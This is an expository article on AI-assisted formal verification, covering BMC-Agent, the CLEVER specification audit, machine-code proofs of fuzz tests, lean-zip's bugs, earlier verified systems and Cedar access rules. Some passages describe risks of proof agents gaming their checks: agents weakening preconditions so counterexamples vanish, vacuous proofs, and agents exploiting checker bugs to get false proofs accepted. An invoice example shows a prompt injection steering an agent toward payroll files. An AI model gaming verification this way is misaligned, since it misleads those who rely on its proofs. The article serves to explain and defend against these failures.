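*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more of this decision to the solver. In its system, BMC-Agent, a language model writes a contract for every function, and CBMC or another checker then tests it. In one example, a function reads four bytes from a given address, and the model first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. CBMC finds a valid address with fewer than four readable bytes, so the model proposes that four bytes must be readable. Before BMC-Agent accepts the stricter precondition, the solver checks whether any known caller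 could violate it. This check matters because a stricter precondition can always make a counterexample disappear, even when the bug is real.

The check covers only callers in the same code base. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a function that other programs can call may still receive a short buffer from one of them.

The researchers ran BMC-Agent on VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines written with a lot of AI help. It reported 43 possible bugs, and manual review confirmed 21. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a model checker, reported 120, of which 20 were real. On 29 Linux driver programs that each contain a reachable error, CBMC alone found 10 of the errors and BMC-Agent with CBMC found 18. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 fixes based on BMC-Agent's findings, and the researchers had confirmed 68 defects in eleven other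 projects.

This is strong evidence that BMC-Agent finds bugs. There is less evidence about its reports that a function is safe. BMC-Agent with CBMC never declared a program safe across 36 faulty benchmark programs, including the 29 drivers. But the benchmarks supplied the property to check. On ordinary code, BMC-Agent has to infer the specification, and it could miss a bug if that specification is too weak.

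### Specifications written by AI

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) directly compare human and AI specifications. They audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the English, prove it equivalent to the reference, and then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

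The researchers ran three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove the two specifications equivalent had to explain why, if possible with a counterexample. The audit concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings.

In 15 cases the reference uses "and" where it should use "if … then", or the other way round. One problem involves a modulus (the number you divide by to get a remainder), which has to be positive. The specification should require a correct result only if the modulus is positive. Instead, it requires both that the modulus is positive and that the result is correct, which no program can satisfy when the modulus is zero. Another 12 cases have missing brackets. Some references describe the wrong task, including one that specifies decryption instead of encryption.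 One accepts a program that always returns −1.

The agents often proved programs correct against these flawed references. Claude did so for 34 of the 81 entries with a flawed reference or supporting definition.

Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be vacuous. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the form

$$\forall f:\; \big(\forall x\; P(f,x)\big) \Leftrightarrow \big(\forall x\; Q(f,x)\big)$$

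where *f* is a program, *x* an input, and *P* and *Q* the two specifications. If no program can satisfy either one, both sides are false for every *f* and the theorem holds, even if the specifications have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

Claude's own specifications did much better than the references. The audit found errors in 10 of those written with a simple prompt, and in 2 of those written with added guidance and test cases. Most of the errors were missing requirements, not mistakes in Lean. The agents made these judgements, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. The problems are short and most come with a fairly clear description, so I would not expect the same error rate for a permission checker whose developers haven't written down all its rules.

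On real projects, the model usually sees the code as well as the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) notes that the model may then describe what the code does instead of what it should do, so a faulty program would pass when a faithful specification should make it fail.

### Planting a bug

The easiest way to check for a vacuous proof is to add an assertion that is always false. If the tool still reports success, no execution reaches that point. Sun and colleagues describe such a probe for contradictory assumptions, and BMC-Agent does not count a run that checked no conditions as a success. An always-false assertion would have exposed the mistake in x86_64 immediately.

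It would not have exposed the flaw in mlkem-native, where executions do reach the check. Replacing the property with its opposite would not help either, because the property compares a value with itself and the tool would correctly report that the two never differ. A developer could expose the flaw by changing the function to overwrite the buffer when the flag is not zero, then rerunning the proof. The proof would still succeed, which would show that the contract does not check what it was meant to.

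*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) automates this for chip designs. Its system plants many faults, runs the AI-written assertions on each faulty design, and returns the undetected faults to the language model so that it can write better assertions. The score is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{faults detected}}{\text{faults planted} - \text{invalid faults}}$$

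and good sets of assertions typically reached 90 to 100%. An undetected fault does not always mean a weak specification, since its effects may appear only after the bound. The choice of faults matters too. Vulnerabilities that developers have already had to fix, like the 60 in the AutoSOUP experiment, are a more realistic test than random edits.

A function model, which stands in for a real function during a proof, can hide a bug in the calling code if it never returns a value that the real function could. The agent in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) therefore has a tool that checks whether each function model allows everything the real function can do. The agent can read the project's code but not change it, so it cannot make a proof pass by editing the program.

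Planted bugs show whether a specification detects faults, but someone still has to compare the specification with the original requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and Henniger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements to measure how well an automatic judge makes this comparison. A third of the statements are rewrites with the same meaning, so a judge cannot score well by marking every edited statement wrong.

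Most developers have time to test their proofs by planting bugs. At the median of 0.62 seconds per proof, checking a hundred proofs would take about a minute.

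## Machine-code proofs for inputs up to 64 MiB

Anthropic and the start-up Theorem avoided much of the trouble with specifications by taking them from fuzz tests that people had already written. In October 2026 they published proofs that 239 such tests, from 123 open-source libraries, do not crash on any input smaller than 64 MiB (2^26 bytes, given as 64 MB in news reports). According to EconoTimes, all the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

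Many libraries of this kind read files and other outside data, which is much of what the ordinary code in a deployment pipeline does. In the invoice example, a spreadsheet in the shared folder is usually a ZIP archive of XML files, so the agent's tool needs a decompressor and an XML parser before the model can receive any numbers. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can choose the bytes that both components read.

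### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test is a short function that takes some bytes and passes them to the library. One for an XML parser might look like this, in simplified C:

```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Parser *p = create_parser("UTF-8");
    parse(p, data, size);
    free_parser(p);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function millions of times with different bytes and records any crash. The test doesn't define what the parser should return, so it specifies only that the parser shouldn't crash.

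To get a theorem, one keeps the function and replaces the fuzzer's inputs with all possible inputs:

$$\forall x:\; |x| < 2^{26} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{program } B \text{ exits normally on } x$$

Here *B* is the compiled test and the library code it uses, *x* is the input, and |*x*| is its length in bytes. The number of inputs that satisfy the condition has more than 160 million digits.

The conversion from test to theorem was automatic, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude then had to prove the theorem. Automatic conversion avoids AI-written harnesses that assume too much, since the theorem assumes nothing about the input except its length.

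A carelessly written test can still weaken the theorem. Some fuzz tests return early if the input is longer than, say, 1,024 bytes, to save the fuzzer time. The theorem for such a test would formally cover inputs up to 64 MiB but establish nothing about how the library handles inputs above that limit. Anyone who relies on one of these proofs should read the test first, which usually takes a few minutes.

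The 64 MiB limit also differs in kind from the loop bounds in most Kani and CBMC proofs. A parser may run its main loop once per byte, so a tool that unrolled the loop would need up to 67 million copies of its body. A Rocq proof can use an invariant instead, as in the message counter, so that its length doesn't depend on the input size.

### Why machine code

The same line of C can behave differently depending on how it is compiled. The verification company Runtime Verification found this when it translated C code from an operating-system kernel into Rust and fuzzed both versions together. The C code computes the size of an image buffer as bits per pixel × width × height ÷ 8, using signed 32-bit numbers. For an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each, the product before the division is 2^31, one more than the largest number that fits.

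Standard C doesn't define the result of such an overflow, and a compiler may assume that it never occurs. The kernel's developers compile with a flag that makes the number wrap round to a negative value. Runtime Verification's harness left out this flag, so the compiler optimised the code differently and the two versions' results didn't match.

A proof about the C source has to assume one of these meanings and assume that the compiler uses the same one. A proof about the machine code doesn't need either assumption, because compilation has already fixed the meaning.

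Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that a model of machine code can be simpler than a model of a programming language, which leaves less to trust. The same model works for programs in any compiled language and for handwritten assembly. The main attraction, according to OpenNET, is that nobody has to rewrite an old C library in a language designed for verification.

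The drawback is that the proofs are much longer. Machine code has no variables, types or arrays, only registers and numbered memory locations, and the proof has to reconstruct what these represent. The typical 600,000-line proof covers a program of about 18,000 RISC-V instructions, according to OpenNET, which is roughly 33 lines per instruction.

OpenNET gives the total as about 180 million lines, while Keles gives it as a billion. The smaller figure fits the other numbers better, since 239 proofs of about 600,000 lines each would come to 143 million.

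### What happens when a proof gets stuck

A made-up example shows how a proof attempt can expose a bug. This RISC-V code copies *n* bytes of a message into a 64-byte buffer:

```
loop:  beqz a2, done      # stop if no bytes are left
       lbu  t0, 0(a1)     # read one byte of the message
       sb   t0, 0(a0)     # write it to the buffer
       addi a0, a0, 1     # move to the next buffer position
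       addi a1, a1, 1     # move to the next message byte
       addi a2, a2, -1    # one byte fewer to copy
       j    loop
done:
```

Suppose the buffer starts at address *b*. Register a0 starts at *b* and register a2 starts at *n*, which the program has read from a one-byte length field in the message. Each pass raises a0 by one and lowers a2 by one, so their sum never changes:

$$a_0 + a_2 = b + n$$

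This is the loop invariant. Whenever the program writes a byte, a2 is at least 1, so the address it writes to is at most *b* + *n* − 1. The last address in the buffer is *b* + 63, so the write is safe if *n* is at most 64. The prover now has to show that *n* is within this bound.

The proof requires the message length to be at most 64 bytes, the size of the buffer. If earlier code rejects longer messages, the prover has to derive this limit from that code and carry it forward to the loop. Without such a check, the one-byte length field can hold any value up to 255, and a message with a length of 65 writes one byte past the end of the buffer.

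A bounded model checker would return a message like this as a counterexample. A proof assistant usually leaves the statement unproved, and someone has to work out whether it is false or merely hard to prove. Language models are useful here because they can read the surrounding code, construct an input and run the program on it.

When Claude found a real bug, it could patch the code, and work then started again on the patched program. In the example, the patch would reject any length above 64, which supplies the missing fact and lets the proof continue. But the patch also moves later instructions to different addresses, so even parts of the old proof unrelated to the loop may need repair.

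Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in this way, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years despite regular fuzzing of these libraries.

One bug in the project needs an input of about 20 MB to trigger it. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find it because they mostly use small inputs, which run faster. A proof limited to inputs of up to 1 MB would not have covered it either. An attacker could still send such an input, since many email services accept attachments of that size.

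The project also ran a test with seven planted bugs, and fuzzing missed five of them. If a planted bug can cause a crash within the theorem's limits, no correct proof of the faulty program can exist, however rare the input that triggers the crash. Seven bugs are too few to show how often fuzzing fails. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that fuzzing misses would run from about 29% to 96%.

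### The scope, item by item

The setting that the proofs describe differs from most real services in nearly every respect:

| | In the proofs | In a typical service |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One fuzz test and the library code it reaches | Other functions and settings as well |
| Processor | A formal description of RISC-V | x86 or ARM |
| Linking | Static, with the small C library musl | Dynamic, with the larger C library glibc |
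| Operating system | A model of how Linux runs one process | A real Linux kernel |
| Threads | One | Often many |
| Memory | A fixed amount | Whatever the host can spare |
| Input | Under 64 MiB | Whatever the service accepts |

The first row is easy to overlook. The project has about two fuzz tests per library, and a library can have hundreds of functions. Even a function that a test calls may behave differently in use. The XML test above passes a whole document to the parser in one call. A service that parses a document in pieces as they arrive over the network also needs code that saves the parser's state between pieces, and this test never runs that code.

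Because of the restrictions in the processor and linking rows, hardly anyone runs the exact programs in the theorems. Anthropic concedes, in a sentence Leip quotes, that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM with glibc. In a statically linked program, the library code is part of the program file, so one proof can cover all of it. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, so it may run with a different version of glibc on every machine.

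The patches do carry over to x86 and ARM builds, because they change the C source, where most memory bugs originate.

In a single-threaded program, no other part of the program can change a value between two instructions. A service that shares one parser between two threads without proper locking could free the same memory twice, even if every proof about the single-threaded program is correct.

If the host has less memory than the proof's model assumes, a memory request that always succeeds in the proof may fail. The program then enters error-handling code that may never run under the theorem's assumptions. Developers test such code less than the rest, so it's a likely place for bugs.

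The input limit is the easiest condition to enforce, since a service can reject larger files before they reach the parser. But it has to apply the limit to each component separately. The compression method in ordinary ZIP files can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000, so an archive of around 65 KB can expand to more than 64 MiB of XML. The archive would be far below the decompressor's limit, but the XML parser's proof would not cover the expanded file.

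### A proof for an x86 program

A week after Anthropic and Theorem published their results, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 brought verification closer to ordinary machines. Leip describes a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, from the moment Linux starts the process until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The project had begun only in mid-September.

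x86 has a far more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. It carries several versions of common functions and picks the fastest one for the processor it finds. One of these functions, strcmp, compares two pieces of text. The version that glibc chose on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while musl's version for RISC-V has 14 instructions with 4 jumps. A plain C program on x86 with glibc also runs through around ten times as many distinct instructions as one on RISC-V with musl before it reaches *main*, the function where the programmer's own code begins.

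The proof assumes the processor of the developers' virtual machine. On a different processor, glibc might use a version of strcmp that the proof doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that memory requests to Linux always succeed and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs.

Its main statement specifies how every run that reaches *main* ends. It allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may write before crashing. The statement alone would therefore permit a program that always crashed before *main*. A single test run that reaches *main* rules this out.

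Zellic has so far shown that such proofs are possible on x86, but it has not produced a set of verified libraries. If the approach scales, a company could ask for a proof about the processor and C library that its service uses.

### Mistakes that don't crash

A program can meet the requirements of all 239 theorems and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with these mistakes, called logic bugs, in which a program's behaviour conflicts with the implicit rules of how it should work. In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether a run went wrong. A crash is a general-purpose oracle because it is a fault in almost any program, but recognising a logic bug requires knowing what the particular program is for.

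Consider an agent whose output contains this tool call, in the common data format JSON:

```
{"tool": "read_folder",
 "path": "/shared/invoices",
 "path": "/private/payroll"}
```

When the name "path" appears twice in a tool call's JSON, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the permission checker keeps the first and the tool keeps the last, the checker approves access to the invoice folder, but the tool opens the payroll folder. Both parsers exit normally, so a proof that neither can crash remains true even though the agent reads files it isn't permitted to read.

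Crash-freedom also sets no limit on how long a program takes. A parser that takes a week to process some 60 MB file still meets the requirement if it eventually exits normally. An attacker could use that file to block the service.

In the December study, Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Combining this kind of search with proofs makes sense because a language model can find violations of rules that nobody has written down, which a proof can't check.

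When code has a written specification, a proof can show that the code follows it, not only that it doesn't crash. As part of the October project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib decompression code conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. A proof of conformity rules out a decompressor that silently returns the wrong data, which a no-crash proof would miss.

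Few programs have such a document. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a proof that it behaves as Python should. Agents often write short Python programs to do calculations, so a verified interpreter would be useful in a pipeline. But the proof relies on a formal description of Python's behaviour, and the interpreter would reproduce any mistake in that description.

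The researchers therefore compared the new interpreter with CPython, the standard one, on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. Like the fuzzing of Keel, the comparison tested an assumption behind the proof.

### Signal's encryption code on ARM

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, which followed in November 2026, proves security properties largely unrelated to crashes. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied it to Signal's library compiled for 64-bit ARM processors, which most phones use. They describe their results as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

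An AI agent wrote these specifications in Lean under human guidance; fuzz testing could not have supplied them. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so the agents can't succeed by proving an easier statement.

Two of the properties concern an attacker who steals a key in the middle of a conversation. Forward secrecy means that the attacker still can't read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the attacker also loses access to later messages once the two phones have exchanged new secrets. A simplified scheme shows how both can work. After each message, each phone replaces the current key with

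$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i, s_i)$$

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and *s* is a new secret that the two phones have just agreed on. An attacker who steals *k*₅ can't work backwards to *k*₄, because that would mean reversing *H*. The attacker can't compute *k*₆ either without the new secret *s*₅. Signal's actual method, the Triple Ratchet, is considerably more elaborate. The proofs also cover the handshake in which two phones agree on their first key, including a guarantee that this key stays secret.

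Arguments of this kind depend on how the proof treats *H*. Chaudhuri and colleagues use both of the usual approaches. A symbolic proof assumes perfect cryptography: the attacker can compute *H* from its inputs but can never reverse it, and can open an encrypted message only with the right key. Under these assumptions, the proof can cover every way an attacker might intercept, replay or recombine messages. But the result would also hold for a version of *H* that is easy to reverse in practice, because the model doesn't include the strength of *H*.

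A computational proof is closer to reality. It treats the attacker as any program with limited computing time and shows that the attacker's chance of success is very small, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for such a program to solve.

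## Bugs found in verified software: lean-zip and earlier systems

The proofs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are weeks old, so outsiders have had little time to look for bugs in the verified programs. Researchers have tested several older verified programs much more thoroughly and found bugs in all of them, though almost never in the parts proved correct.

### lean-zip and its theorem

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a great many programs contain a copy of it. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. The result is lean-zip. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how the work went. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and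 then stated and proved theorems about it. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and received little human guidance.

The main theorem is

$$\forall d, \ell:\; |d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

where *d* is the data, |*d*| its length in bytes and *ℓ* the compression level. In words: for any data under 1 GB, compressing it and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

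The 1 GB limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. Lean's logic admits only functions that terminate, and one way to guarantee this is to give a function a supply of "fuel" that shrinks with every step. Claude chose enough fuel for 1 GB. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. Lean's slides from June 2026 show a version without it, in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem holds for any data that fits within that size.

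The theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced. A file from an attacker probably didn't come from lean-zip's compressor, so the theorem doesn't determine what the decompressor does with it. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. lean-zip has other proofs, for example about its checksums, and the tests it passed are evidence that it can read real zlib files.

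### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. The author gave Claude a copy of the code without its theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up too early. The author also removed an optional link to the original C library so that only the Lean version would run.

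Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. Claude also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times, and four inputs crashed it.

Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found a denial-of-service bug in the part that reads ZIP archives and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses to reserve memory and read files.

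Both bugs involve the compressed size that a ZIP archive records for each file it contains. lean-zip's archive parser passed this number to the runtime as the number of bytes to read, without checking whether the archive was that long. A 156-byte archive could record a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The runtime then tried to reserve that much memory, failed, and stopped the program. The standard unzip program avoids this by first comparing the recorded size with the size of the archive.

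The buffer overflow needs an even larger number. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, because each array begins with a 24-byte header. It did this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to zero at 2^64. For the largest possible value, *n* = 2^64 − 1, the result is

$$(2^{64} - 1 + 24) \bmod 2^{64} = 23$$

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and copied the file's contents into memory beyond them. The parser with a four-byte length field in the earlier example had the same fault, but here only the top 24 of the 2^64 possible values make the sum wrap.

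The overflow affected any Lean program that let an outsider choose how many bytes to read. Lean's developers fixed it within days. According to the release notes for Lean 4.29.1 (14 April 2026), the runtime now reports that it is out of memory instead of overflowing, and it also checks the arithmetic on related paths. lean-zip's developers have to add the archive parser's missing size check separately, and the post mentions a pending fix only for the runtime.

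### Why the proofs missed both bugs

No theorems covered the archive parser. The blog's author had at first described the stripped copy, including its archive handling, as purely verified code, which shows that even a specialist can misjudge what a proof covers.

A theorem about the parser would not necessarily have helped, because Lean's logic does not model running out of memory. A parser proved to always extract the right files could still crash on a 156-byte archive. The theorem would have had to include a property such as "never requests more bytes than the archive contains". A parser check enforcing that property would also have stopped the crafted archive from reaching the runtime bug.

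The runtime is part of the trusted computing base. The theorem about compression still holds for the functions as Lean's logic defines them, but the running program also includes the runtime. Some programmers would object to the post's title because the proved code contained no bug. That objection is fair to the people who wrote the proofs, but the distinction would matter little to someone who lost data because of a malicious ZIP file.

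The absence of memory errors is impressive for a compression library, given zlib's history, but it's weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems because Lean itself prevents most memory errors. The archive parser, also written in Lean but without any theorems, had no memory errors in its own code either. To test the theorem directly, a fuzzer would have to compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original.

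### CompCert and seL4

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in CompCert in 2011. CompCert's proof guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the C source prescribes, but it didn't cover the whole compiler. They used differential testing on 11 compilers, with randomly generated C programs as input. If two compilers turn the same valid program into code that gives different results, at least one of them is wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that they found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. According to *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!*, none of CompCert's bugs were in its verified optimisation passes. They were in the unverified front end, which reads the source text and prepares it for the verified part.

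The compiler tests are better evidence for verification than the lean-zip experiment, because they checked the property that CompCert's developers had proved and found many violations of it in other compilers.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, and its developers finished a proof in 2009 that its C code meets its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of assembly and the hardware were correct. Researchers later removed the compiler from this list by extending the proof to the machine code for ARM processors.

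The hardware assumption is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. These processors do some work in advance, and when they discard it, traces remain in the cache. A proof that covers only the official effect of each instruction can't rule this out. seL4's developers had to add a defence for affected Intel processors, although nobody had found a mistake in the proof.

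### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified research systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several machines so that the service survives if one fails. The machines need a protocol to agree on the order of changes, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

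The researchers found 16 bugs but none in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

Most of the shim bugs could crash or hang a server, and some could corrupt data. Verdi, for example, separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not handle those characters inside a client's data. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first. The server then sent one reply too many, and later requests received answers meant for other requests. A client that asked for the value of "key1" got the value of "key2".

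Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value.

One crash came from code that Verdi had generated from its proved program. When a machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries called itself so many times that the program ran out of stack memory. The proof did not limit how much stack memory the program could use.

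Specification bugs are harder to notice because they cause no failure in the current program. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to execute the same request twice. Its code filtered out duplicates, but the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and did not consider duplicate filtering part of what they had promised. The other specification bug was an assertion in a Chapar client that could never fail because it only repeated the condition of the "if" around it. Some of the harnesses that Kolyakov and colleagues examined had a similar flaw.

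The worst tool bug could make IronFleet report any program as verified, including one that asserted "false". The build tool read the verifier's error count but ignored a later message that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. With no prover running, the verifier found no errors, so the tool built the program. In another case, a user who interrupted verification saw a report that the files had passed.

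Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports from four unverified distributed systems over one year. Twelve concerned protocols, with at least one from each system. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are larger, have far more users and do much more than the verified research prototypes. Still, they spent eight months searching the verified systems specifically for protocol bugs, which is a serious test.

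Their explanation is that a verified component can violate its property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides it. Two unrelated mistakes will rarely match. I expect this protection to be weaker when one AI system writes both the code and its specification, since it could misunderstand the requirement in the same way twice.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

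The tool bugs in IronFleet were all outside the kernel, the part that checks the reasoning. In July 2026, Lean had a bug in its kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, on 25 July, and Lean accepted it even though it was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after he reported the bug.

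The cause was an incomplete check on certain nested data types, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). A malicious proof could exploit it even when a reviewer used comparator, a tool for validating Lean proofs. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, so running both checkers would normally add protection. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda, which its developers had only recently fixed.

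In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short "proof" of the theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The "proof" exploited a bug in a function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel. Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These bugs don't cast much doubt on older proofs, because a proof is unlikely to rely on an obscure bug by accident. They matter more when an AI agent searches for a proof and counts as successful whenever the checker accepts one. Such an agent may well find and exploit a bug, so anyone who receives its proof should recheck it with up-to-date versions of more than one checker.

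### Four kinds of failure

The bugs in these systems fall into four kinds, each of which calls for a different test:

| Failure | Examples | A way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified neighbouring code | lean-zip's archive parser, CompCert's front end, Verdi's snapshots | Fuzz the complete program |
| Wrong or missing specification | IronFleet's repeated requests, Chapar's assertion | Plant a bug and rerun the proof |
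| Wrong environment model | Chapar's reliable network, Verdi's unlimited stack, seL4's processor | Lose packets, restrict memory, attack the hardware |
| Faulty tool or runtime | Lean's memory allocation, IronFleet's build tool, Lean's kernel | Submit false statements, use a second checker |

Some bugs fit more than one row. Chapar's duplicate packets are a fault in the shim layer if the shim should have filtered them out, or in the environment model if the proof should have allowed for them. Chapar's developers suggested repairs of both kinds. They could stop using UDP or add acknowledgements, so that the real network behaves more like the assumed one, or model the network more realistically and prove the protocol again.

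Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that target these assumptions instead of the proved code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The code at the boundary was usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing it thoroughly takes much less work than testing a whole system. Some of the tests are very simple. For instance, checking whether the verifier rejects a program that it must reject would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's build tool.

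### What "verified" should mean

Keles wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling a whole program verified, but accepts that calling CompCert and seL4 "verified" did not cause much confusion in the past. Proofs took so much work, and mattered so much to a researcher's reputation, that readers could assume the properties were worth proving. Other experts reviewed the proofs and built systems on top of them, but the software still had bugs.

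AI has removed much of that protection. Keles guesses that it has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than experts can review. Someone who sees the label today can't assume anyone has read the specification. He also points out that some software has no single notion of correctness. An engineer can define precisely what a database should do, but the requirements for software closer to the user depend more on taste and demand.

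The proofs arguably did what they were supposed to do. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* describes the clean result for lean-zip's own code as more remarkable than the two bugs, and Fonseca and colleagues conclude that verification made the protocols more reliable. On this view, constant warnings about the limits of proofs could lead people to undervalue a method that works better than the alternatives. Ordinary tests can also miss requirements and rely on faulty tools.

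The reply is right about the proved parts, but it doesn't really conflict with Keles's advice. CompCert's optimisation passes deserve more trust than its front end, and calling the whole compiler "verified" hides the difference. Likewise, users know what they can rely on if they're told that lean-zip's decompression reverses its compression, but calling lean-zip "verified" suggests that it's also safe to open a stranger's archive.

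De Moura hopes to remove the gaps by verifying one layer of software after another. He argues that two components proved against a shared specification are guaranteed to work together. This would prevent many of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found at the boundaries, but only if the shared specification covered what the proofs left out, such as how much memory a component may request and what happens when a packet arrives twice.

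## Cedar: proved permission rules tested against the running code

lean-zip runs the same Lean code that its theorems describe. Amazon Web Services took another route with Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. Cedar's developers proved properties of a short model written in Lean, wrote the production engine separately in Rust, and tested the engine against the model. AWS now uses Cedar to decide which tool calls an AI agent may make.

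### Permit and forbid rules

An application that uses Cedar keeps its access rules apart from its own code. Before a sensitive operation, it sends Cedar's engine a request that names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource. Two rules for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
    action == Action::"read_folder",
    resource in Folder::"shared"
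);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"read_folder",
    resource
) when { resource.confidential };
```

Suppose the agent requests to read "invoices", a folder inside "shared" that isn't marked as confidential. The permit rule matches and the forbid rule doesn't, so Cedar allows the request. Then a malicious invoice causes the model to request "payroll", which someone has put inside "shared" and marked as confidential. Both rules match, and Cedar denies the request because forbid always takes precedence. If the agent tries to delete a folder, neither rule matches, and Cedar denies the request because no rule permits it.

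For a request *r*, a set of permit rules *P* and a set of forbid rules *F*, the decision is

$$\text{allow}(r) \iff \big(\exists p \in P:\ p \text{ matches } r\big) \wedge \neg\big(\exists f \in F:\ f \text{ matches } r\big)$$

Cedar ignores any rule that fails with an error, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain in *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This is harmless for a permit rule but dangerous for a forbid rule. If someone misspelled "confidential" in the example, the forbid rule would fail every time and the agent could read the payroll. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes by checking the rules against a schema, a list of the types and attributes the application uses. It doesn't rule out arithmetic overflow, so Cedar could still ignore a forbid rule that adds two numbers from a tool call if the model supplied numbers large enough to overflow.

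### A model in Lean

The Lean model has 1,673 lines and covers the engine and the validator. The Rust code has 15,693 lines, including a parser that the model leaves out. Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of the model. Four concern decisions: forbid overrides permit, Cedar denies a request that no permit rule matches, every allowed request matches some permit rule, and rule order doesn't affect the decision. The fifth is that Cedar can skip rules that are irrelevant to a request without changing the answer. The last two are that every function terminates and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error.

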